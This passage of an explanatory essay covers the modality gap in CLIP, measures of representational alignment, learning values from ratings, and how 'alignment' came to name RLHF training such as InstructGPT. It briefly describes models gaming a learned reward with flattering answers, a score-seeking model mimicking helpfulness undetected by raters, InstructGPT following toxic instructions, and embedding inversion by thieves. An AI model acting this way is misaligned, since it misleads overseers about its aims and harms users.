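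Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, because the gap remained in an experiment designed to remove the other suspected causes. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes it to an imbalance of information between images and their captions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes it to dimensional collapse, in which embeddings vary in only a few of the available directions. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues argue in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient, and show gaps forming in simulations without it. They prove that if the image and caption embeddings start as tight, well-separated clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. Training then aligns the clusters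 in every other direction but leaves the gap in place, provided a further condition holds, as it approximately did late in their simulation.

### Does closing the gap help?

Whether a gap between image and caption embeddings affects the ranking depends on what the program compares. Suppose every embedding has one coordinate that records only its modality, 0.5 for images and −0.5 for captions. This coordinate lowers the similarity of every image-caption pair by 0.25. If a user gives the program an image and asks for the best caption, every candidate's score drops by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

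If a user typed a query to search a collection of texts and images, each text would gain 0.25 for sharing the query's modality and each image would lose 0.25, so a text would score 0.5 higher than an equally relevant image. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that removing the gap substantially improves this kind of search.

The gap also affects how well items can be grouped by subject. A cat photograph may have the right caption as its nearest text, but if all the photographs and all the captions are on opposite sides of the space, a program that sorts items by distance may separate photographs from captions instead of cats from dogs. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with an extra loss term that pulls true pairs together. The extra term clearly improved the grouping, but the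 gains in finding the right caption were small or inconsistent.

Real embeddings don't keep modality in a single coordinate, so the method used to remove it also matters. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, compared several methods on CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They found that one direction accounted for at least 94.4 percent of the squared distance between the average image and text embeddings. The table below shows how three of their methods changed the results. Higher is better in every column, and the last two columns use scores from 0 to 1.

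| What the method removes | Zero-shot classification, percentage points | Finding the caption or image | Searching a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average offset along that direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Everything along that direction, then rescaling to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| The full average of each modality, then rescaling to length 1 | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

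All three methods helped with the mixed collection but made it harder to find the right caption or image, though the last one only slightly. Classification accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Sharma and Saxena examined the first method more closely and found that it changed 27 percent of the classifications. It turned 7.8 percent of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The offset had acted as a bonus or penalty that differed between category names.

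Chowers and colleagues avoid this by moving the captions only in directions in which the captions don't differ from one another. Every caption's squared distance from a given image then changes by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. Closing the gap this way didn't change accuracy in their tests, as they had proved. Models like CLIP can lose more than 6 percent of their accuracy when a user rewords the caption template, for example from "a photo of a dog" to "photograph of the dog", and closing the gap reduced this loss in the tests.

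This is good evidence that the gap does harm, but its size is a poor guide to a model's quality. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap didn't change in step with classification accuracy as the text encoders grew. Liang and colleagues had improved accuracy on one image collection from 90.1 to 90.8 percent by *widening* the gap, and on another from 54.1 to 56.5 percent by narrowing it. Since they reported the best gap they found for each collection, some improvement was likely whatever the gap's real effect.

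### Whole captions and their parts

The same loss can also be low when a model hasn't learned how the parts of a caption fit together. Suppose a training batch contains a photograph of a dog chasing a cat, and the model has to pick out its caption from thousands of others about boats, pizzas and weddings. A text encoder that encoded only the words "dog", "cat" and "chasing", and not their order, would usually be enough. The order matters only if the batch also contains "a cat chasing a dog", which will seldom happen by chance.

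Each item in Winoground, a test that Tristan Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". An encoder that ignored word order would give both captions the same embedding. Each caption would then get a probability of exactly 0.5 at any temperature, so the program could only guess, and it would choose the right caption for both images one time in four.

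Thrush and colleagues found that none of the models they tested, including CLIP, did much better than chance, even though these models could match ordinary captions to photographs well. The result covers only models available in 2022, so it doesn't show how well newer ones handle the same captions.

Captions also leave things out. A person who photographs a red cup on a wooden table may write only "my new cup", which does little to help a model connect the picture with red or wood. *Two Effects, One Trigger* confirmed that contrastive models favour objects over other features, and related this to what captions tend to mention. More images with the same kind of caption wouldn't obviously help. A training program could make models more sensitive to word order by adding "a cat chasing a dog" to the batch as a wrong answer for a photograph of a dog chasing a cat.

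## Comparing a network's representations with a person's

CLIP's training puts images and captions into one space, but a network and a person share no such space. The network represents a dog as a list of numbers, and the person represents it as a pattern of activity across many neurons. Nobody can say which neuron corresponds to which number, but researchers can still test whether the network and the person treat the same things as similar. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines *representational alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. These systems might be a network and a person, two networks, or a person and a monkey.

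The same idea is also called latent space alignment, concept (or conceptual) alignment, systems alignment, representational similarity and model alignment. A safety researcher would probably take "model alignment" to mean that a model does what people intend. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues say that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers keep rediscovering one another's ideas under new names and repeating one another's mistakes. For example, "cross-model alignment", a 2023 method for connecting an image network to a text network, was essentially linear regression, which neuroscientists often use for the same purpose.

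"Getting aligned on representational alignment" sorts this work by three aims. *Measuring* alignment means scoring how similar two systems' representations are, without changing either system. *Bridging* also leaves both systems unchanged, but finds a transformation that maps their representations into a shared space, as registration does for two laser scans. *Increasing* alignment changes at least one of the systems, as CLIP's training changes its encoders.

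### Comparing tables of distances

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, is a way of measuring. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It doesn't require anyone to know which neuron corresponds to which number, only which item is which:

1. Show the same items to both systems.
2. For each system, make a table of the distances between its representations of every pair of items.
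3. Calculate how strongly the two tables correlate.

Suppose a network places a dog at (0,0), a wolf at (3,0) and a car at (3,4), and a person rates the difference between each pair from 0 to 10. A second network has the same space rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with the dog at (0,0), the wolf at (0,6) and the car at (−8,6).

| Pair | Network | Turned and doubled copy | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
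| Dog and wolf | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Wolf and car | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The correlation between the network and its copy is 1, the highest possible score, even though the wolf and the car have different coordinates in the two spaces. A shifted copy or a mirror image would also score 1. Roboticists reject mirror images because a robot can't move in a way that produces one, but the direction of an axis in an embedding space is usually set by chance during training.

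The correlation between the network's distances and the person's is 0.79. It falls to 0.5 if we compare only the order of the distances, because the network places the dog further from the car than the wolf is, and the person does the reverse. Three pairs are far too few for a real study; fifty items would give 1,225 pairs.

In one of the first uses of RSA, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people. They recorded from the monkeys with electrodes and from the people with a brain scanner. Electrodes and scanners measure different things, so the researchers compared the tables of distances instead of matching the raw recordings number by number. The tables for the two species showed similar patterns in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

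The result also depends on the choice of items. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture usually go together, so a network that sorts by texture can score as similar to a person who sorts by shape. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would show the difference, because the network would group it with elephants and the person would group it with cats.

### Centered kernel alignment

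*Centered kernel alignment*, CKA for short, compares tables of similarities instead of distances. In its most common form, the program first subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. It then multiplies the embeddings of each pair of items coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, including each item paired with itself. If K is the table for one network and L the table for the other, then

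CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all entries. In the example, the average of the three points is (2, 4/3), so the dog moves to (−2, −4/3) and the car to (1, 8/3). Their similarity is −2 − 32/9, or about −5.6. In the turned and doubled copy it is about −22.2, because turning the space changes none of the similarities and doubling it multiplies them all by four. The top and bottom of the formula therefore both grow by a factor of four, and the score is again 1.

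Different measures can give opposite answers. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99 percent of its neurons to signal A and 1 percent to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. The two would look identical under linear regression, which can amplify the weaker signal, but very different under RSA. Both systems contain the same information but emphasize different parts of it, so the right measure depends on whether the researcher cares about the information or the emphasis. Naming the measure isn't always enough, because researchers estimate CKA in several ways and the choice can change the score considerably.

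### Mapping one space onto another

A score of 1 means that two spaces have the same shape, but we need the transformation between them to work out where a new item would go.

Suppose the first network's three points are embeddings of the English words "dog", "wolf" and "car", and a network trained on French puts *chien*, *loup* and *voiture* at (0,0), (0,3) and (−4,3). A 90-degree rotation moves each English word onto its translation. If "bus" is at (2,4) in the English space, the same rotation moves it to (−4,2), and a program can translate it by finding the French word nearest that point.

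With a dictionary of known word pairs, finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which the singular value decomposition solves as it does for laser scans, except that a reflection is acceptable here. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues published a method that needs no dictionary. They first trained a second network to distinguish mapped English embeddings from real French ones, and adjusted the mapping to make this harder, which gave them a rough fit. They then used pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and solved the Procrustes problem exactly.

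The second stage closely resembles ICP, and the first stage supplies the good starting point that ICP needs.

Neuroscientists use Procrustes transformations too. People's brains differ in form, so warping their scans to a standard anatomy loses information. *Hyperalignment* instead maps different people's brain responses into a common space, where researchers can average them.

How well such a mapping works depends on how similar the shapes of the two spaces are. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and family relations had the most similar neighbours from one language to another. Words for common actions and for natural kinds, such as animals and plants, matched much less well, and no rotation can remove that difference.

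In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues extended unpaired translation to the embeddings of whole texts. Their method, vec2vec, uses neural networks to translate embeddings from one model's space into a shared space and then into another model's space. The networks are trained, among other things, so that an embedding translated to the other model's space and back ends up close to where it started. The researchers warned that somebody who steals a database of embeddings may be able to recover information about the original documents, even without access to the model that produced the embeddings.

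### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that the representation spaces of networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *MAME*, a study of human and machine vision). The name refers to Plato's view that what we see are shadows of a more basic reality. Photographs and sentences are both produced by the same world, so a network that models either well may have to capture the same regularities. The main evidence was that more capable models have more similar representations, even when one handles images and the other text.

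*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that two artefacts distort this evidence. The first is width, the length of a network's embeddings. For two unrelated sets of random embeddings of 1,000 items, the usual CKA score is about 0.09 if each embedding has 100 numbers and about 0.8 if each has 4,000. Long random embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both sets every item resembles itself and little else, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score. Larger networks tend to have longer embeddings, so their scores could rise without any convergence.

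The second artefact comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

The correction is to shuffle the items in one network, so that the dog's embedding may carry the label "car", and calculate the score again. Repeating this many times shows how high the score gets when there is no real correspondence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise with model size largely disappeared after this correction for CKA and other measures of the overall geometry. It remained for measures of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. So the wolf may be the dog's closest neighbour in two networks even if the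 distance between them differs from one network to the other.

This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form of the hypothesis. The test supported agreement on neighbours but not the stronger claim of agreement on the whole geometry, which would imply it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls its result a refinement, not a refutation, and names the weaker version after Aristotle. It also warns that similarity scores have no true scale, so it reports whether there is evidence that networks converge and doesn't claim proof. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

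Even if networks converge on similar representations, these may differ from people's. *MAME* found a good match between models and human observers for high-level image features, but a mismatch in the early stages of visual processing.

### Training on human judgments of similarity

Ordinary image classifiers also differ from people in how they arrange broad categories. A classifier may represent lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they share colours, textures or backgrounds. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this by increasing the classifiers' alignment with people.

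The researchers used a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out. People's answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, to imitate an existing set of answers. The teacher matched the human answer 61.7 percent of the time, and the highest achievable score was 66.7 percent because people don't always agree. The researchers then drew new sets of three images from ImageNet, used the teacher to estimate how likely people would be to choose each image, and trained several other vision models to give the same probabilities.

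They tested the results on new human judgments. On sets drawn from broad categories, the original models chose the majority's answer 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the trained models did so 66 to 69 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 percent. People agreed with one another only 62 percent of the time, but a model can exceed that rate because it has to match the majority rather than any particular person. The trained models also tended to be less certain about sets that took people longer to judge. Before training, this relationship was weak or absent for broad categories.

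The models' accuracy also rose in 32 of 40 cases when they had to learn each category from a single labelled image. On a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

These results cover which images are alike and what they show, but not what a system would do or whose interests it would serve. Yet the 2024 preprint of the paper lists "AI alignment" as its first keyword, and the abstract describes a path toward more "human-aligned artificial intelligence systems". The phrase fits in one sense, because a model that no longer confuses lizards with plants judges images more as people do.

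### Concepts before values?

One argument for connecting the two senses, from *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), is that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. The paper gives the example of a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and this child might both want equal shares and still disagree about how to divide the juice, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

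Machines can have the same problem. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. If a system with this error were told to protect wolves, it might protect snow instead.

Even when a chatbot uses the right words, it can be unclear what they stand for. Rane and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, part of a rabbit, or a rabbit at one moment in time, and what the linguist observes fits all three.

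The argument is convincing for instructions that depend on a concept, but too strong as a general requirement. Another of their examples is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, it lacked the concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A car that braked for anything solid in its path would not have killed that person, even without a concept of a pedestrian. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues make a related point about sorting algorithms, which can work in very different ways and return the same list.

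Concepts matter more when a system has to apply what it has learned to cases nobody anticipated, and researchers can test this claim.

### Learning values from ratings

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like representations help a program learn what people value. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". One group of people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities, and another group rated how similar the actions were.

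The researchers then obtained similarity tables from 20 language and embedding models and used a method much like RSA to measure how well each table matched the human one. GPT-4's table matched best, with a correlation of 0.40, and the lowest correlation was 0.06.

Each table served as the fixed representation of a simple learning program. In the first phase, which lasted 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten available actions each turn and received people's average rating of that action, with a little random noise. The available actions always came from the same set of 25. The program used the table to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. In the second phase, it received no feedback and had to choose among the other 25 actions.

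Programs with more human-like tables generally chose better in the second phase. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the match with people and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. Human-like tables didn't help for difficulty, one of the ten qualities. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends on who is doing it.

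Two further tests make it less likely that the correlation across 20 models arose only because better models do better at everything. In one, the researchers gradually moved each model's table toward the human one, and the model's performance improved. In the other, they compared the human table with one that treated actions as similar when their descriptions had similar lengths. While learning morality, the program with the human table chose an action rated below 50 about 38 times in 1,000 turns, compared with about 594 times for the program with the length table.

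The evidence that human-like representations make the learning itself safer is more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like tables made slightly more choices rated below 50 during the first phase. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra choices were rated just under 50, while severely bad ones were rarer. When nine chatbots made the choices directly, the link between human-like representations and higher ratings was very weak (a correlation of 0.10). Most of the chatbots made almost no immoral choices, which left little room for improvement.

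The relationship may not be linear, either. In simulations, Wynn and colleagues found that a badly matched table was worse than no table. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had earlier found that both highly aligned and highly misaligned models were better at learning a new task from a few examples than those in between.

### Identical representations, opposite preferences

Wynn and colleagues say that representational alignment is helpful for learning values but not sufficient. Their method for predicting ratings shows why. If the rating scale is shifted so that its midpoint is zero, good actions have positive ratings and bad ones have negative ratings. In the simplest case, the program has the rating of one action and multiplies it by that action's similarity to a new one. If stealing a quarter has a rating of −40 and its similarity to stealing candy is 0.8, the program predicts −32 for stealing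 candy and avoids it.

A second program could have the same table of similarities but a teacher who approves of theft. This teacher rates stealing a quarter +40, so the program predicts +32 for stealing candy and looks for candy to steal. The two programs have identical representations and generalise equally well from what they were taught. With more examples the formula is longer, but it is still linear in the ratings, so reversing the sign of every rating reverses the sign of every prediction.

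Even a representation that captures exactly which actions are morally alike can have good and bad reversed, and RSA would not detect it. In their simulations, Wynn and colleagues built the best-matched tables from the moral scores themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3, so that actions with close scores counted as similar. Reversing the sign of every score leaves all the distances unchanged, since 3 and 2 are as far apart as −3 and −2. RSA would therefore rate the reversed scale as a perfect match to the original.

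Rane and colleagues themselves observe that people conceive of the world in similar ways yet disagree about values, often violently. For example, two siblings who both want to inherit the same house agree about which house it is.

Representations and preferences are harder to separate in a real network. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that a system's representations constrain what it can learn to do, and are themselves changed by what it learns. They also mention "representation engineering", in which researchers look for a direction in a model's internal space related to honesty and push the model along it. A human-like space might make such a direction easier to find, but researchers still have to choose which way to push, and pushing the opposite way could make the model less honest.

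Shared representations may make values easier to learn, but they don't determine which values a program learns. They can also make bad values easier to learn, since a program that needs only a few ratings to learn honesty may need only a few to learn dishonesty. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments with people, the values came entirely from the ratings, an average of 20 responses for each quality from English-speaking internet users in the United States. A different group of raters could have taught the same program different values without changing its table of similarities.

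## How a named problem became a stage of language-model training

Companies now train chatbots much as Wynn and colleagues trained their small programs. People judge which outputs are better, and training makes similar outputs more likely. Developers call this work alignment. Safety researchers had chosen the name some years earlier for a problem about machines far more capable than any that then existed.

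### Where the name came from

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that AI researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem.

Russell worried about very capable machines with what Bengio and colleagues call a misspecified goal. If the formula that scores outcomes depends on only some of the things the machine can affect, getting the best score often requires pushing the others to extremes. For example, a program that drives a delivery van and is scored only on trip time would do best by speeding past a school, because the formula doesn't account for the children's safety. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

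The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, changed its vocabulary at about the same time. Drafts of its research agenda still used the older phrase "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014, but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared on 14 November, but the dates don't show who influenced whom.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that Russell suggested the word "alignment" to people there before anyone used it publicly. Someone who later asked Russell at an event reports that he denied coining the name. MIRI's earlier drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a little-cited conference paper in 2002. Most of this history depends on people's memories. If Bensinger's is right, Liberman's guess that Yudkowsky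 took the word from ordinary educated English omits Russell's suggestion.

Bensinger also explained why MIRI dropped "value" from the phrase. The word might have led people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. It could also suggest that people and machines each have values that should move toward each other, which left unclear which side was supposed to change. According to another recollection from MIRI's side, "Friendly AI" had a similar fault because it made the problem sound like giving a machine kind feelings. The institute wanted a more neutral word.

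*AI alignment*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the word by comparing AI to a rocket, which engineers have to point in a particular direction once they have built it. The article rejects the rival name "control problem" because it suggests that the rocket is already heading the wrong way and somebody has to wrestle with it. It also rejects "AI safety", because that name suggests a separate topic that engineers can add later. Engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of building bridges, since a good bridge has to stay up.

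The image is geometric, and a real rocket's navigation unit does need the initial alignment described earlier. But that procedure only measures which way the rocket points, while someone has to turn Arbital's rocket toward the right place. Arbital's definition also includes the outcome, since it describes alignment as the research topic of how to build advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. An AI that had excellent intentions but misunderstood chemistry badly enough to kill people would not meet that standard.

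### Intent without competence

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, gave the word a narrower meaning, partly through a misunderstanding. He had been writing about "the control problem", a name he took from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a 2017 email discussion, Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" instead. Christiano adopted it, though he later thought he had misread what Bensinger wanted it to cover.

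Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with its human operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His example is an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. Christiano considers the assistant aligned because it was trying to please H and was only mistaken about H's tastes. Teaching it more about those tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

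The same reasoning applies to much larger errors. An aligned AI might overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

The definition also doesn't require H's wishes to be good. Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. If H wants to swindle pensioners, an AI that tries to write them persuasive letters is aligned with H. The definition also excludes methods that make an AI harmless without changing what it is trying to do, such as locking it in a very secure box.

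Christiano admits that all this is imprecise, because nobody knows quite how to apply "trying" to a machine. He thinks it would be simplest, but mistaken, to say that a trained system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. He finds "what H wants" even harder to define precisely.

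He repeated the definition on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, and gave it the more specific name "intent alignment". Some researchers now call the broader sense "outcome alignment" to distinguish the two.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Unlike Christiano's similar definition, this one excludes the assistant who brings apples to someone who wants oranges. An agent must both understand the user's intentions and achieve them, so the definition includes competence again. Behaviour is also much easier to observe than what an agent is trying to do, and later work on language models adopted this definition.

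### Training GPT-3 on people's choices

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. It could do many tasks but didn't reliably do them when asked. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher on existential safety, gives translation as an example. If a user typed a short list that paired "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange", then typed "Apple" and an arrow, GPT-3 could be expected to continue with "Pomme". To get a translation, users had to write text that the translation would naturally complete.

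Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a misaligned objective, since predicting a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method that Christiano and others had first developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games. (Christiano is also one of the paper's authors.) They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

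1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
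3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

The second step breaks each ranking into pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score r₁ and the other answer a score r₂, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

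The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had reversed the scores, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The reward model's loss is the average over all the pairs.

Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change these differences, so it wouldn't change the loss. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike an error of 2 centimetres between two scans. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the contractors' own answers. CLIP's loss also stays the same when all the similarities shift by the same amount.

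The third step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors. Given enough training, the language model may start to produce text that scores highly even though people would dislike it. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

score = reward − 0.02 × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the language model now gives the answer, and p_start is the probability the earlier model gave it. For example, the reward model might score a plain answer 1.5 and a flattering one 1.7. If the plain answer is as likely as it was at the start, its score stays at 1.5. If the flattering answer has become a million times more likely, the logarithm is about 13.8 and the penalty is about 0.28. This lowers its score to 1.42, so training favours the plain answer.

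### What the raters preferred

The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. The figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt that showed it how to respond to instructions. In the best-known comparison, contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

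The comparison shows how much of GPT-3's ability went unused when people simply asked for things, since the small InstructGPT had no more knowledge than the large GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

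The InstructGPT models also learned some of the raters' habits. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told the raters to reward humility about what one knows. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories without questioning the premise, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

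How toxic InstructGPT's output was depended on the user's instructions. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Under Christiano's definition, we would also expect this behavior from a system aligned with a user whose wishes are bad.

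### Aligned to whom?

Ouyang and colleagues ask this question in a heading of their paper, and their answer is unusually specific. They say InstructGPT was aligned to the stated preferences of about 40 contractors, who worked under instructions from OpenAI.

The company hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, two firms that supply contract workers. Nineteen of them answered a demographic survey: 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Most comparisons had only one rater. When several contractors judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73 percent of the time.

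OpenAI's researchers had a large influence too. They wrote the rating instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and the customer waiting list began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer's interests may differ from those of the customer's users. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website as long as possible.

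Two checks suggest that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of individual contractors. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained on the choices of four, and predicted those of the fifth. The predictions were 69.6 percent accurate, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose choices were in the training data. Separate raters who supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, by about the same margin as the contractors did. But these raters came from the same two firms, so the result doesn't show what other groups would prefer.

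The standard also changed between training and evaluation. The contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explained that making a model put harmlessness first would have required difficult decisions about when it should refuse, which they left for later work.

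"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" explicitly does not claim that the contractors, the researchers or the customers are the right source of preferences. It also says that no one can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once. One possibility it suggests is to train models that different groups can adapt to their own values, though such a model could still affect people outside the group.

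### The alignment tax

Training on people's choices lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax*. If the loss is large, developers and customers have a reason to use a more capable, unaligned model instead.

To reduce the tax, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original task, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the drops in score on all the tests, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag. It still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well, because the reward fell considerably and the reading scores never fully recovered.

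For the largest model, the first and third steps took about 1.8 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was at that time more cost-effective than training larger ones.

In Christiano's sense, a model that gets worse at French while trying just as hard to help is no less aligned, and the lost French is a side effect of something other than alignment. But the contractors' preference ratings combine intent and competence. If InstructGPT writes a clumsy story when asked for one in French, a rater may mark it down whether the model wasn't trying to do what the user wanted or was bad at French.

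### From motives to outputs, and to a procedure

Ouyang and colleagues describe the definition of alignment as historically vague and confusing. They aimed for models that act as users intend, and for practical purposes counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Measuring honesty requires comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. They could not determine what InstructGPT believed, so they instead measured truthfulness, or whether its statements about the world were true.

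This substitution was sensible, but it changed the standard from the system's motives to its outputs. A model trying only to get high scores could work out that helpful answers get them, and then give the contractors the same answers as a model trying to help. Their ratings couldn't distinguish the two models, although only the second is intent-aligned. Conversely, the assistant who buys apples passes Christiano's test, but a disappointed rater would mark it down.

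After InstructGPT, researchers devised simpler ways to train on preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting language models to new languages, lists several that don't learn a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both with their probabilities in the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses individual outputs labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. *InstructionCP* describes this as a way to "align the model with human preferences".

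To "align" a language model has come to mean putting it through a stage of training after it learns to predict text and before it goes on sale. Developers can complete this stage without achieving its aim.

The same people often made these changes. Christiano, who defined alignment in terms of motives, also helped write the InstructGPT paper, and its training method addressed a problem he cared about. The word "alignment" gradually came to cover the problem, the measure and the method.

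### The quarrel over the word

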